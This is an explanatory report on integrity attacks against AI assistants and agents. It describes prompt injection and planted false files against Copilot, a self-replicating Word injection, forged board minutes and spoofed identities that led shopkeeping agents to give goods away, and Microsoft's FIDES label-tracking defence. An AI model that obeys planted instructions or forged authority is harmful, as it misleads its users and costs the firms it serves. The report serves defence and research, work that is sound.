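|---|---:|---:|
| Claim of priority | 74 s | 336 s |
| Request not to cite | 213 s | 623 s |
| Claim of confidentiality | 284 s | 672 s |
| Request not to cite, once a claim of priority had worked | 38 s | 87 s |
| Claim of confidentiality, once a claim of priority had worked | 57 s | 104 s |

These delays probably reflect how long Copilot takes to index new files. Copilot searches a stored index that it updates at intervals, so a new file has no effect until the index includes it. Adding more false files slowed the attack. With ten among 100 genuine files, a claim of priority took 84 seconds to take effect instead of 74. A long delay therefore doesn't mean that the model was unlikely to follow a false file.

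The delay for a claim of priority rose from 336 to 587 seconds when the attacker had access to only half of the 500 genuine files. Indexing is a harder explanation to apply here, because what the attacker can read shouldn't affect the index. The paper doesn't explain the increase.

The paper also doesn't report how many times the researchers tried each attack or how often Copilot ignored the planted text. A trial produces a time only if the answer eventually changes, so failures would not appear in the table. The experiment shows that these attacks could work on Copilot in 2024, but a firm can't use it to estimate how often they would succeed.

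### Success rates from a later study

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, measured how often a similar attack succeeded on four other systems, all running GPT-5-mini. For each of 921 factual questions, he added one false passage to a collection of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. In the plain version, the passage only gave a wrong answer. In the discrediting version, it also claimed that sources with the correct answer were out of date, similar to one of the claims the Texas researchers had used.

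The figures below cover only questions that a system answered correctly without the attack and for which it found the false passage.

| System | Plain false passage | Discrediting passage |
|---|---:|---:|
| One search, ten passages | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent that can search repeatedly | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate among ten agents, one passage each | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Model that works through about 2,600 passages in parts | 16.1% | 24.4% |

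A plain falsehood of the kind that failed against Copilot fooled the simplest system about half the time, so Eve's first attempt might have succeeded with a different question or on a different day. The discrediting claim made both that system and the agent that could search repeatedly much easier to fool.

The system that read 2,600 passages had the best result, but it took a median of 79.5 seconds per question, against 11.0 for the searching agent. Korn could not tell whether it reasoned better or had more correct text to weigh against one false passage. A company may not have that much correct text, since one region's fourth-quarter revenue, for example, might appear in only one report. The debating agents resisted the discrediting claim about as well as the plain one, but they gave no definite answer to 41.4% of the questions even without an attack.

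### Deleted files and copied figures

Eve can try to hide the attack by deleting the file. Copilot kept using a deleted false report for about 42 seconds. Anyone who asked during that time received the false information with a dead link, and in the printed example Copilot named Alice as the author. If Eve instead removed the false text and kept the file, the text still influenced answers for about 74 seconds. The same delay can expose secrets, because Copilot could still use a genuine file for about 164 seconds after it was deleted.

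Mandy (2024), in the Symmetry Systems article *ConfusedPilot*, lists persistence after removal among the key findings, but forty-two seconds of persistence is short. Eve would need to know almost to the minute when Bob would ask. An administrator could probably also trace the deletion in SharePoint's logs, even if Bob could not.

Copies are a more lasting problem. Suppose Bob pastes Copilot's answer into a planning memo and shares it. The memo contains Eve's claims under Bob's name, and Copilot can retrieve it when another colleague asks about the region. Eve can then delete her report, and her claims will remain in the memo. RoyChowdhury and colleagues say they chained two of their attacks, but they don't measure how far false figures spread. They found that Copilot would not create a new document from a deleted file, so most copying would have to happen while Eve's report was still on the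 drive.

In integrity terms, Bob has endorsed the figures without checking them. Taint tracking could prevent this if pasting the text also gave the memo the label of Eve's report. It would fail if Bob read the answer and typed the figures into the memo instead, unless the firm treated everything he wrote afterwards as tainted.

By 2026, Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, had shown that hidden instructions in a document could make Copilot for Word alter figures in a report and copy the instructions into it, so copying no longer depended on someone like Bob. When a colleague used that report as source material, the same thing could happen again. In the example in En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), the first document comes from a compromised website, but an employee could also put it on the shared drive.

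Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March. A fix in early April blocked his original wording, but by 9 April he had a new version that manipulated financial figures. Microsoft's second fix, on 14 July, upgraded the model to GPT-5.5. Måløy reproduced the attack the next day with GPT-5.6. When he published on 28 July, 144 days after his first report, the attack still worked. Copilot had 30 million paid seats at the time (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*).

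Måløy advises users to treat documents from outside the company as untrusted. That helps with the first file, but the second comes from a colleague who doesn't know anything is wrong with it.

### How Microsoft responded

The Texas team presented its work in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference, and Microsoft then contacted the team, according to Mandy. Two news outlets asked Microsoft for comment, but neither Montalbano, in *ConfusedPilot Attack Can Manipulate RAG-Based AI Systems*, nor The Stack reported a reply. Montalbano credits Microsoft with "practical mitigation strategies", but Mandy attributes these to the researchers. The strategies include limiting who can edit the files Copilot searches, auditing those files for unauthorised changes, keeping sensitive data separate and having people verify important answers.

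Properly configured access control would not have stopped Eve, because she was entitled to save a sales document and share it with her director. Yet on their website, *ConfusedPilot*, the researchers mostly blame companies that set up access control badly. They also report the same problem there in systems built on Llama, Vicuna and OpenAI models, but the paper has results only for Copilot.

Microsoft (2025) describes defences that include tools for detecting injected instructions and firm blocks on known ways of leaking data. These blocks protect confidentiality but don't prevent false answers. Microsoft (2026) does address misleading answers, reporting numerous real attempts to plant lasting recommendations in the memory of AI assistants. In its example, a chief financial officer gets biased advice about cloud providers because of a button they clicked weeks earlier. Those attempts came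 through web links rather than colleagues' files, but the harm is of the same kind.

### Why a check on actions would not have helped

In Eve's attack, Copilot only searched and answered. Bob was allowed to run the search and to read every file it returned. A policy that blocked payments, deletions and outgoing messages would not have stopped the attack, because the action that mattered was Bob's decision to close the sales operations. In the Word attack, Copilot does change a file, but the user has asked it to edit that file.

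The low-water-mark rule doesn't help much either. Copilot's answer would carry Eve's level, but Bob could still read it. Taken literally, the rule would then lower Bob's own level and stop him, a sales director, from making regional decisions. The firm couldn't reset his level the way it can reset an agent's, by restarting it with an empty context.

Biba's strict policy would have worked, since an assistant answering at a director's level could not have opened Eve's file. David Sancho of the security company Trend Micro told The Stack he favored something similar, a closed set of documents to which internal users can't freely add instructions. That seems sensible for quarterly revenue, because the firm knows who produces the official figures. For most other questions, it would deprive Bob of useful information. If Eve wrote a truthful note that a large customer was about to leave, Copilot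 couldn't tell him.

Clark and Wilson's approach protects the decision. The firm could treat revenue as a constrained data item and require anyone closing a sales region to use figures from the accounts. Bob could still ask Copilot for a quick overview, and he would find out that its answer was wrong before he closed a region, provided Eve could not write to the accounts.

### Showing the author and their standing

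The failed attack suggests a simpler defence. Bob had a chance of spotting the fraud because he saw two reports and two names. But Copilot also named Eve when her claim of priority succeeded, so an author's name isn't enough by itself. Bob would also have to know that Eve doesn't produce the regional figures and notice that the answer left out Alice's report. A note beside the answer could tell him that the source was a saleswoman's file and that the regional manager had written another report on the same subject. This seems likely to help, but the Texas team didn't test it.

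Such a note would have to come from ordinary software, using SharePoint's records, because Eve got the model to drop a citation just by asking. The software should also list every file it gave the model, including those the answer doesn't mention. It can't reliably tell which file produced which sentence, but the full list would have shown Bob that Alice's report existed. Readers can't count on the model to point out the conflict. Under the discrediting attack, Korn's simplest system presented both answers, without choosing between them, only 10.9% of the time.

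Another option is to show the model each source's standing and let it weigh the sources. The evidence for this is weak. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a test of Astute RAG, a system that keeps the source of each passage visible while the model resolves disagreements. Doing so raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 on another. The system's source labels recorded where a passage came from, which is less useful than knowing whether its author is responsible for the figures.

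Models respond strongly to claims of authority. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that a note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source" overturned 45–88% of correct trivia answers in seven of eight models. That deference could help the firm if it controls the label, but if the label is just text in the model's context, Eve can type one into her report.

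## Project Vend: office staff give a shopkeeping agent forged documents

The agent in Project Vend acted by itself, whereas in the Copilot experiment a person still had to act on the false report. In 2025 Anthropic let an agent based on its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent set the prices, and every employee there could message it on Slack, a workplace chat service. Late that year, journalists at The Wall Street Journal got a newer version to give its stock away by showing it minutes of a board meeting that never took place.

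### The shop at Anthropic

The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, built the system and restocked the fridge. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, covers the first phase, which lasted about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, email Andon Labs, keep notes, talk to customers on Slack and change prices at the checkout.

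Staff persuaded Claudius to give them discount codes, and then to apply the codes to prices it had already quoted. Some staff got items for free, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube, a heavy metal block that became an office craze. Claudius often quoted prices for the cubes without checking what they cost. Buying a large batch to sell at a loss caused the shop's steepest fall in value. One employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when 99% of customers worked at Anthropic. Claudius then announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it resumed within days.

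Another employee got $200 out of Claudius by saying that it had already promised a discount. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, described this in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*. Claudius did turn down orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, which a model can learn to refuse in training. But to check whether it promised someone a discount last week, a model needs a record that the customer can't write to.

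### Copied names

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and technology companies, with more than 500 users. The Slack connection gave the agent only each user's display name. Some users copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and got the agent to agree to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). No order went through, because a person still had to approve the final purchase.

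Slack recorded which account had sent each message, but the agent didn't have that information. Giving it a fixed account number with each message would fix much of this, provided the agent used it every time. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers changed their display name on Discord, another chat service, to match the name of an agent's owner. In their existing channel, the agent checked the user ID and refused. In a new private channel, it accepted the name and complied with requests to shut down the system, delete files and reassign admin access. The paper suggests a partial remedy, which is to put the owner's permanent ID in the agent's standing instructions.

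An agent can know who wrote a message and still misjudge what that person is allowed to decide. Two of Andon Labs' agents made this mistake with customers who didn't need a false name. One agent invented a board of directors for its business and appointed a customer it trusted as chairman. The other agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000.

### A second agent as manager

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. They gave it a customer database, an inventory system that always showed what the shop had paid for each item, a web browser, and a way to collect payment before ordering. They also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as CEO to set sales targets and rule on Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers.

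Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) shows that the business improved. By the end of the phase, weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, and the shop had expanded to New York and London. Seymour's contribution is doubtful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of an item instead of part of it. Seymour rejected over a hundred of Claudius's requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable despite its CEO.

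Anthropic gives more credit to procedure. Its staff prompted Claudius to research a new product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price or delivery time to the customer. The quotes became higher and the waits longer, but both were more realistic. Claudius could still skip this step because it was only an instruction to a model, whereas Clark and Wilson's enforcement rules stop a program from running. The effect of the procedures is also hard to isolate, because the models, tools and prompts improved over the same months, and Anthropic notes that employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals.

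Claudius remained easy to mislead about who had decided what. During a vote on the new CEO's name, one employee claimed that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", a suggestion from a colleague called Mihir. Claudius accepted this without evidence. After someone proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected CEO, and the experimenters had to give the job back to Seymour. Anthropic had added no new defences against this sort of manipulation in the second phase.

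### The forged board meeting

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs installed a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal newsroom, where it ran for three weeks. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), by the paper's columnist Joanna Stern, describes two versions of the shopkeeping agent, each of which could set prices without asking anyone. The shop started with $1,000.

The first version used the older Sonnet 3.7, and Stern had to approve its purchases. While only a few colleagues were in the Slack channel, it kept to its rules and refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". Then nearly 70 journalists joined. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a two-hour event at which everything would be free. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism,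 extended the giveaway by making up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. He told Claudius that it was breaking this rule and demanded that it stop charging for goods, after which all prices dropped to zero.

Claudius also bought a PlayStation, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them away. By then the shop had lost more than $1,000. The article's headline puts the loss at "hundreds of dollars", perhaps because the newsroom returned the PlayStation. The price changes needed no human approval. Human approval had stopped the $5 MacBooks, but these purchases went ahead, presumably because the approver was enjoying the experiment too.

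The second version arrived after a week. It used Sonnet 4.5, had Seymour as CEO and could place orders of up to $80 without approval. It ended the free promotion and for a while refused requests for price cuts. Long then posted a PDF that described the shop as a public-benefit corporation registered in Delaware, with a mission that included fun for the newspaper's employees. She also posted minutes of a board meeting, which listed people in the Slack channel as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's approval powers and paused all for-profit sales.

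Claudius told Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and that this looked like an attempt at fraud. Seymour told it to accept nothing until one of four named colleagues had confirmed the meeting. Both responses were sensible, but after the two agents discussed it further, Seymour accepted the board's decision and everything was free again. The Wall Street Journal does not report that any of the four confirmed the meeting.

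The check would have been weak even if Claudius had insisted on confirmation. Seymour asked for verification by an actual board member, but may have taken the four members' names from the forged minutes. One of them was "Rob", evidently the same Rob Barry who had invented the compliance rule. Requiring approval from two people would not have helped much either, because so many people in the newsroom were in on the joke.

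Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius's context had filled up with so many messages that it lost track of its goals and rules. Graham also said the model had fewer guardrails than the one Anthropic's customers use. The setting favoured the journalists too, because they were trying to break the agent, only snacks were at stake, and they worked in an open channel, where someone at an ordinary firm would probably have objected. A dishonest employee would have more to gain and would write a more ordinary-looking document. A firm therefore can't use the trial to estimate how often a forgery would work on its own agents, but the trial does show that an agent can correctly identify a forgery and still end up acting on it.

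### Forged authority compared with injected instructions

Long's documents made a false claim about who had decided what, and a good shopkeeper would have stopped charging if the claim had been true. The documents did not rely on prompt injection. Long posted them openly under her own name, and they contained no hidden commands for a filter to find.

Barry did give a direct order, but customers were supposed to send Claudius requests, so the shop could not have operated with a filter that removed requests from Slack messages. Claudius had no way to find out whether Barry could set company policy, or whether the business had a board. It had only the conversation to go on, and the people trying to deceive it were writing most of it.

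Seymour, the CEO, had the same problem. It learned about the minutes from Claudius, ran on the same underlying model, and had no register of directors to consult. Anthropic observed that Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots for this reason. In integrity terms, a supervising agent that reads Slack, or another agent's summary of Slack, is no more trusted than Slack. Its approval is an endorsement only if it checks a source that customers can't write to.

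The monitoring agents at Andon Labs had a related weakness. To save money, they checked only small windows of recent messages for misbehaviour, and they often couldn't tell whether an agent's statements were true. A monitor like that might notice prices falling to zero, but it couldn't establish whether the owner had ordered the change.

A more stubborn model would help, and newer ones may well hold out longer than Sonnet 4.5 did. But a stubborn model could also reject true claims. In the second phase at Anthropic, an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead. Seymour cancelled the plan after another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. This correction came from a staff member over Slack, just as the false claims did. Andon Labs also found that reminders from well-meaning customers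 helped keep its agents on track.

### What would have blocked the price change

Suppose checkout prices are at level 2, because only the shop's owners should control them, and Slack messages are at level 1. Under the low-water-mark rule, Claudius would have dropped to level 1 when it read Barry's message and lost the power to change prices. Reading the forged minutes would have had the same effect.

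Honest messages would have triggered the rule too. When Stern asked for Chomps beef sticks, Claudius agreed to research them and place an order. Under the rule, it could still have talked to her about beef sticks, but it could not have set a price for them or haggled over a quote, which was much of what people used the channel for. The shop would have been safe, but Claudius would no longer have been running it, because each time someone at Andon Labs would have had to enter the price or start a new session with a request they had checked.

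Clark and Wilson's approach takes less work here. The price becomes a constrained data item, and the only program allowed to change it rejects any price below what the shop paid. Anthropic's inventory system already held the cost of each item. Seymour announced a minimum margin of 50%, under which an item that cost $2 sells for at least $4, but only in a chat message. Checkout software would have enforced that minimum regardless of what was written in the minutes. The $80 order limit is a rule of this kind and would have ruled out a PlayStation.

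A minimum price also limits customer service, because Claudius couldn't sell sandwiches below that price on their last day or give a free drink to someone whose order never came. The rule would need to cover refunds and credits as well, since those rose at Anthropic when discounts fell. Software could allow a refund only against a recorded payment, and only up to the amount paid. That would resolve most honest complaints and leave a few for a person to handle.

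The owners might sometimes want to suspend sales, so the firm needs a list of the accounts that may do so, kept where customers can't edit it, and software that checks the sender's account against the list. Long could still post her minutes and Claudius could still accept them as real, but prices would not change. A genuine promotion would have to wait until someone with a listed account entered it, which for a snack shop might mean a few hours' delay.

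### Office trials in 2026

Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tried out Vendo, an Andon Labs agent meant to buy supplies for attendees. One editor used Claude to write a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff, with instructions for Vendo to treat a request as officially approved. Vendo rejected the letter, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*.

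Vendo's refusal is encouraging, but it was only one letter, and the Journal's agents had also refused at first. Vendo may have refused more because of the goods than because of the letter. Staff had been asking for firearms and marijuana, and Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' co-founder, said he was relieved that getting illegal goods was not that easy. A forged letter asking for a discount on bottled water would have been a better test of whether Vendo could recognise false authority. Vendo did badly at ordinary bookkeeping. With dozens of requests at once, it lost track of orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the conference.

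Petersson said the machine at Anthropic was doing so well after six months that it had become a bit boring, and that he doubted humans could do much better. Models have become better at running a shop. GPT-6 Astra finishes with an average balance of about $15,500 on the leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of the same business. But the simulation has no colleagues in it, and in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Petersson said the biggest reason the first real shop did worse than the simulated one was that human customers could talk to the agent.

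Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of people. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna, an agent at the firm's San Francisco store, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna did so only after someone reminded it of a staff policy it had written itself. That reminder was accurate, but if the agent can't access its own copy of the policy, an employee could "remind" it of a rule that never existed, much as Barry did. To prevent this, the firm would need to keep the policy in a file that staff can't edit and have software fetch it before the agent decides whether to dismiss someone.

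## FIDES: Microsoft's labels that follow data through an agent

The agents in Project Vend kept no record of which parts of their context came from customers. FIDES, a research system from Microsoft, keeps such a record by labeling everything an agent reads, and it checks the labels before the agent acts. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Filtering for injected instructions and training models to ignore them only make attacks less likely to work. A check on labels gives the same result every time, even if someone has fooled the model.

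### How a label travels

The planner is the part of an agent's software that decides what to do with each new message. FIDES attaches a label to every message, tool call, argument and result. It stores the labels in a separate metadata field, so nobody can change them by writing something in a file, such as Eve's claim that her sales report took priority over all others.

In its simplest form, the integrity label is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted). As in Denning's lattice, a mixture of the two is untrusted. The labels spread by fixed rules:

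- The standing instructions and the user's request normally start out trusted.
- A tool's result takes the combined label of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read.
- Whatever the model writes takes the combined label of the whole conversation it received.
- Before a tool runs, a policy engine compares the labels on the call with the rule for that tool, and blocks the call if it fails.

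For a consequential action, the basic rule is that the call and all its arguments must be trusted:

label(call) ⊔ label(argument 1) ⊔ … ⊔ label(argument n) = T

Here ⊔ combines two labels and gives U if either is U, so a single untrusted argument blocks the call. An ordinary agent with these labels behaves much as it would under Biba's low-water-mark rule.

FIDES tracks secrecy separately, using labels that can list the people who may read an item. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

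### Lists of possible writers

Costa and colleagues also define an integrity label that lists everyone who could have written or changed an item. When the agent combines two items, the result's label is the union of their writer sets instead of the intersection. If the four people above were writers instead of readers, any of them could have influenced the summary, so its label would name all four.

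A writer set suits a company better than two trust levels do. Suppose Aisha and Ben work in the manufacturer's finance department and Dario works in the warehouse. The purchase order has the writer set {Aisha, Ben}, while the wiki page with the supplier's account number has a writer set that includes everyone at the firm. A payment order that draws on both documents also has everyone in its writer set, so a payment tool that accepts data only from finance staff would reject that order. A tool that books delivery slots could still accept Dario's edits, because the firm trusts him about the loading dock. With only two levels, a delivery tool that accepted Dario's edits as untrusted data would also have to accept an email from a stranger.

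The set contains everyone who could have written the data, whether or not they did. If Aisha is the only person who has ever edited the wiki page, its label still includes everyone at the firm. Software could narrow the set using the page's edit history, provided the history is complete and staff can't alter it. A writer set also can't show that two people agreed on something. A supplier record that Aisha entered and Ben approved has the label {Aisha, Ben}, and so does a record that either could have changed alone.

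Costa and colleagues did not use writer sets in their policies or experiments, which have only trusted and untrusted data.

### One email task under two planners

In one example from the FIDES paper, a user tells an agent to read the top three emails in the inbox, check them for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. One email contains a request for a meeting with Alice and Charlie on Friday at 3 pm.

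A plain planner needs two tool calls. The first fetches the emails for the model to read, and the second gives the calendar tool the day, time and names. If an email contained a planted instruction, the model would read it before choosing what to do next. With label tracking on, the conversation becomes untrusted as soon as the emails arrive, so the calendar call fails the check even if all three emails are harmless.

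FIDES takes a longer route:

1. The agent fetches the emails. They are untrusted, so the software stores them in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The conversation stays trusted.
2. The model passes the variable to a quarantined model, a second language model that has no tools, and asks whether there is a meeting request. The software restricts the answer to true or false.
3. The main model opens the answer.
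4. If it is true, the main model asks the quarantined model to extract the meeting details, which go into another variable.
5. The main model calls the calendar tool and gives it the name of that variable. The software fills in the details when it runs the call.

FIDES hides only the data that would lower the conversation's label. If a tool returns a list of emails with trusted dates and untrusted subject lines, the model sees the dates, with variable names in place of the subject lines.

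A planted instruction can still fool the quarantined model. But that model can't call any tools, and its only reply to the main model is a yes or a no, which carries at most one bit of information. The software enforces this through constrained decoding, which restricts a model's output to a given format. Opening the answer would normally make the conversation untrusted, so FIDES adds the data type to the label. A policy can then allow a calendar call after an untrusted yes-or-no answer but not after untrusted free text.

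The allowance grows with each question the agent asks. A choice from three actions carries up to about 1.6 bits, and ten yes-or-no answers carry up to 10 bits, enough for 1,024 combinations. A firm that relied on this limit would need to count the answers as well as restrict their format.

An attacker can lie even when the answer is limited to one bit. In the calendar example, the sender of the email decides whether the event appears and supplies its details, including the participants. That is harmless for most meetings. But if the agent checks whether a manager has approved a refund by reading a document that the person claiming it can edit, that person needs only a false "yes" to get the refund.

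### Direct and indirect influence

Costa and colleagues show that label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. The sequence of tool calls an agent has made satisfies this property if running the same sequence on two versions of the company's data that differ only in their secrets would produce the same public data. This means the tool calls haven't copied a secret into a public place.

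The property doesn't cover Denning's implicit flows, in which the choice of tool calls reveals something about a secret. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would essentially mean banning every tool that writes public data once the agent has called a tool that may read secrets.

A similar gap affects integrity. If the policy accepts yes-or-no answers, the purchasing agent can ask the quarantined model whether a supplier is on the wiki's list of approved suppliers, so anyone who edits that list can influence whether the payment happens. A colleague could stop payments to a supplier by deleting one line from the list. The answer would then be no and the agent would make no call, so the policy engine would have nothing to check.

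### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, which Girrens and Wang also used, simulates four settings: an office with email and files, travel booking, a bank and Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attack tasks, and a program checks whether the user and the attacker got what they wanted. Costa and colleagues paired each user task with every attack task in the same setting. They used a version of the attack in which the attacker knows which tools the agent has.

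Against a plain agent running on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, 152 attacks succeeded. FIDES with its label checks switched off allowed 21, because the model could still open untrusted variables and carry on as normal. With the checks on, AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues reviewed them and judged that none was real. In some of the cases they reviewed, AgentDojo had counted a tool call as a success even though the policy had blocked it.

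The plain agent also allowed no real attacks once it had the checks, so the variables are there to let the agent finish more work. The table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking, averaged over the four settings. The second model, OpenAI's o1, reasons at length before answering.

| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain, no checks | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Plain, with checks | 41.9% | 44.4% |
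| FIDES, no checks | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| FIDES, with checks | 50.0% | 60.8% |

With checks on for both, FIDES's task completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than the plain agent's on GPT-4o and about 16 higher on o1. With checks off, its rate was about 24 points lower on GPT-4o and 6 lower on o1, because models sometimes confuse variable names or forget to use the quarantined model. The paper's introduction mentions only the 6-point drop. A firm that now runs an unprotected agent would care more about the total drop from switching to FIDES with checks, which was 34 points on GPT-4o and 23 on o1.

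Newer models should make fewer mistakes with variables, but that won't recover all the lost tasks. In 43.8% of the banking tasks, the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent finds in the data. Many of these tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks the resulting payment on purpose. With o1, FIDES completed 56.2% of the banking tasks, the same as the share that don't depend on the data in this way. Constraining output to yes-or-no answers might recover some of the rest, but Costa and colleagues didn't include constrained output in the version they tested.

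### What the tested policies allowed

The tests used a weaker rule for payments than the basic one. It required the call to come from a trusted conversation but ignored the labels on the arguments. Under that rule, the manufacturer would still lose its €18,400. The agent would put the wiki page in a variable, and the quarantined model would copy out the false account number. The main model would then pass the number to the payment tool without seeing it, so the conversation would stay trusted.

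The basic rule would block this payment because the account number is an untrusted argument. Costa and colleagues also suggest setting separate requirements for each argument, so that a message's recipient must be trusted but its text need not be. For a payment, the firm could require a trusted account number and amount but let the agent copy the reference line from the invoice.

The rule for emails and Slack messages was looser. An agent in an untrusted conversation could send a message if the message contained no untrusted link and every recipient was allowed to read its contents. This stops leaks, but it would let an instruction in Eve's report make Bob's agent tell his team, in Bob's name, that the region was closing.

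The guarantee also excludes attacks that only change what the agent tells the user. One AgentDojo attack makes the agent recommend a destination as "incredibly gorgeous", and Costa and colleagues don't count its success as a failure. Eve's attack on Copilot was also of this kind. FIDES would at least keep the untrusted label on the text, so ordinary software could show Bob a warning beside the answer.

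### Colleagues' emails in the tests

AgentDojo has no integrity labels, so Costa and colleagues added them. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. Attacks used email bodies, so they marked every email body as untrusted, including those from the user's colleagues. In one task, the user wanted a password reset link, and the agent failed to return the right one because it couldn't distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones.

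This labelling would stop a colleague's injected instructions as well as a stranger's. The tests don't show how FIDES would perform if a firm trusted some of its staff, although FIDES would probably complete more tasks. But those staff could then mislead it.

The labels were also based on the list of attacks, so it is less surprising that the checks stopped all of them. A firm has no such list and would have to guess which fields a dishonest employee might use. For instance, the amounts and dates of bank transactions stayed trusted. One user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o decided that a large amount was suspicious and changed the password without opening the untrusted description. A bank records amounts accurately, but the sender chooses them, so an attacker might be able to trigger the password change.

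### When colleagues write the trusted data

Costa and colleagues illustrate their threat model with a search of a corporate database, which returns trusted data, and a search of the public web, which returns untrusted data. This distinction makes sense if all the attackers are outside the company.

Suppose the manufacturer counts its wiki as a corporate database. FIDES then does not hide the "Supplier contacts" page, and the main model reads it in full. The conversation stays trusted, the account number is a trusted argument, and the payment passes even the basic rule. The agent is as exposed to the dishonest employee as it would be without FIDES. The main model would also have read any instruction that employee had added to the page.

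The manufacturer could mark everything its staff can edit as untrusted. That would protect the payment if the firm also checked the arguments, but the agent would then treat the finance department's supplier file as being as untrusted as a web page and couldn't pay anyone. To avoid this, someone has to go through the firm's data and decide which sources are safe enough for which actions, because FIDES only enforces those decisions.

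FIDES also trusts the user by default, though developers can change this. The default is reasonable for a personal assistant, whose user would mostly be attacking themselves. In the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, however, the users were customers trying to get free snacks. Under the default, Barry's demand that the shop stop charging would have started out trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) also trusts the user, along with the main model and the tools' code.

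### The release in Agent Framework

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates it with an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A stranger files a report that ends with a fake system message that tells the agent to read a file of secrets and post the contents publicly. The agent may read the file, but doing so makes the conversation private, so FIDES blocks the public comment. FIDES would also stop the agent from changing any code, because the bug report is untrusted.

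The product has the two integrity levels but no writer sets. Microsoft's other prototypes are similar, although they can name individual readers. In one example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an agent answers emails for Alex. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has also emailed him. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read what it writes, so it can't reply to Marco without approval. This protects Priya's figures, but the prototype's integrity labels would not show the agent whether Priya or Marco had supplied a figure.

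The same article describes labels for GitHub data that mark files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. If a colleague with access to a private repository planted an instruction in an issue there, the agent would treat it as trusted data.

### One untrusted read and the approval prompt

In the release, once the main model reads untrusted text directly, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops that text. To avoid this, the software by default puts untrusted results in variables, as the research version does. The agent then often has to work from a quarantined model's summaries, each of which requires an extra model call.

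Microsoft is considering labels that fade when the software summarizes older parts of a conversation. This would let an agent regain its abilities during a long job, but it could also remove a label that is still needed. A summary of the wiki page might well include the supplier's account number, which would be no more reliable than before.

Researchers use the term "label creep" for the steady spread of restrictive labels. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it in systems of different sizes and layouts. The number of agents and the way they divided up the tools strongly affected how far labels spread. Some features of the layout correlated closely with how much useful work the system lost (a rank correlation of up to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match). A firm might therefore reduce label creep by giving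 the wiki search and the payment tool to different agents, provided the payment agent doesn't take its instructions from the search agent.

When a call breaks a rule, the product blocks it by default. Developers can choose to ask a person for approval instead, who sees the tool's name and the label that caused the problem. In the wiki case, a finance clerk would learn that a payment involved untrusted data. They would probably also see a real supplier, a genuine invoice and the correct amount, and might well approve it. An "untrusted" label doesn't include the information the clerk would need to catch the fraud, which is that the account number came from a wiki page, who last changed it, and whether it matched the finance record.

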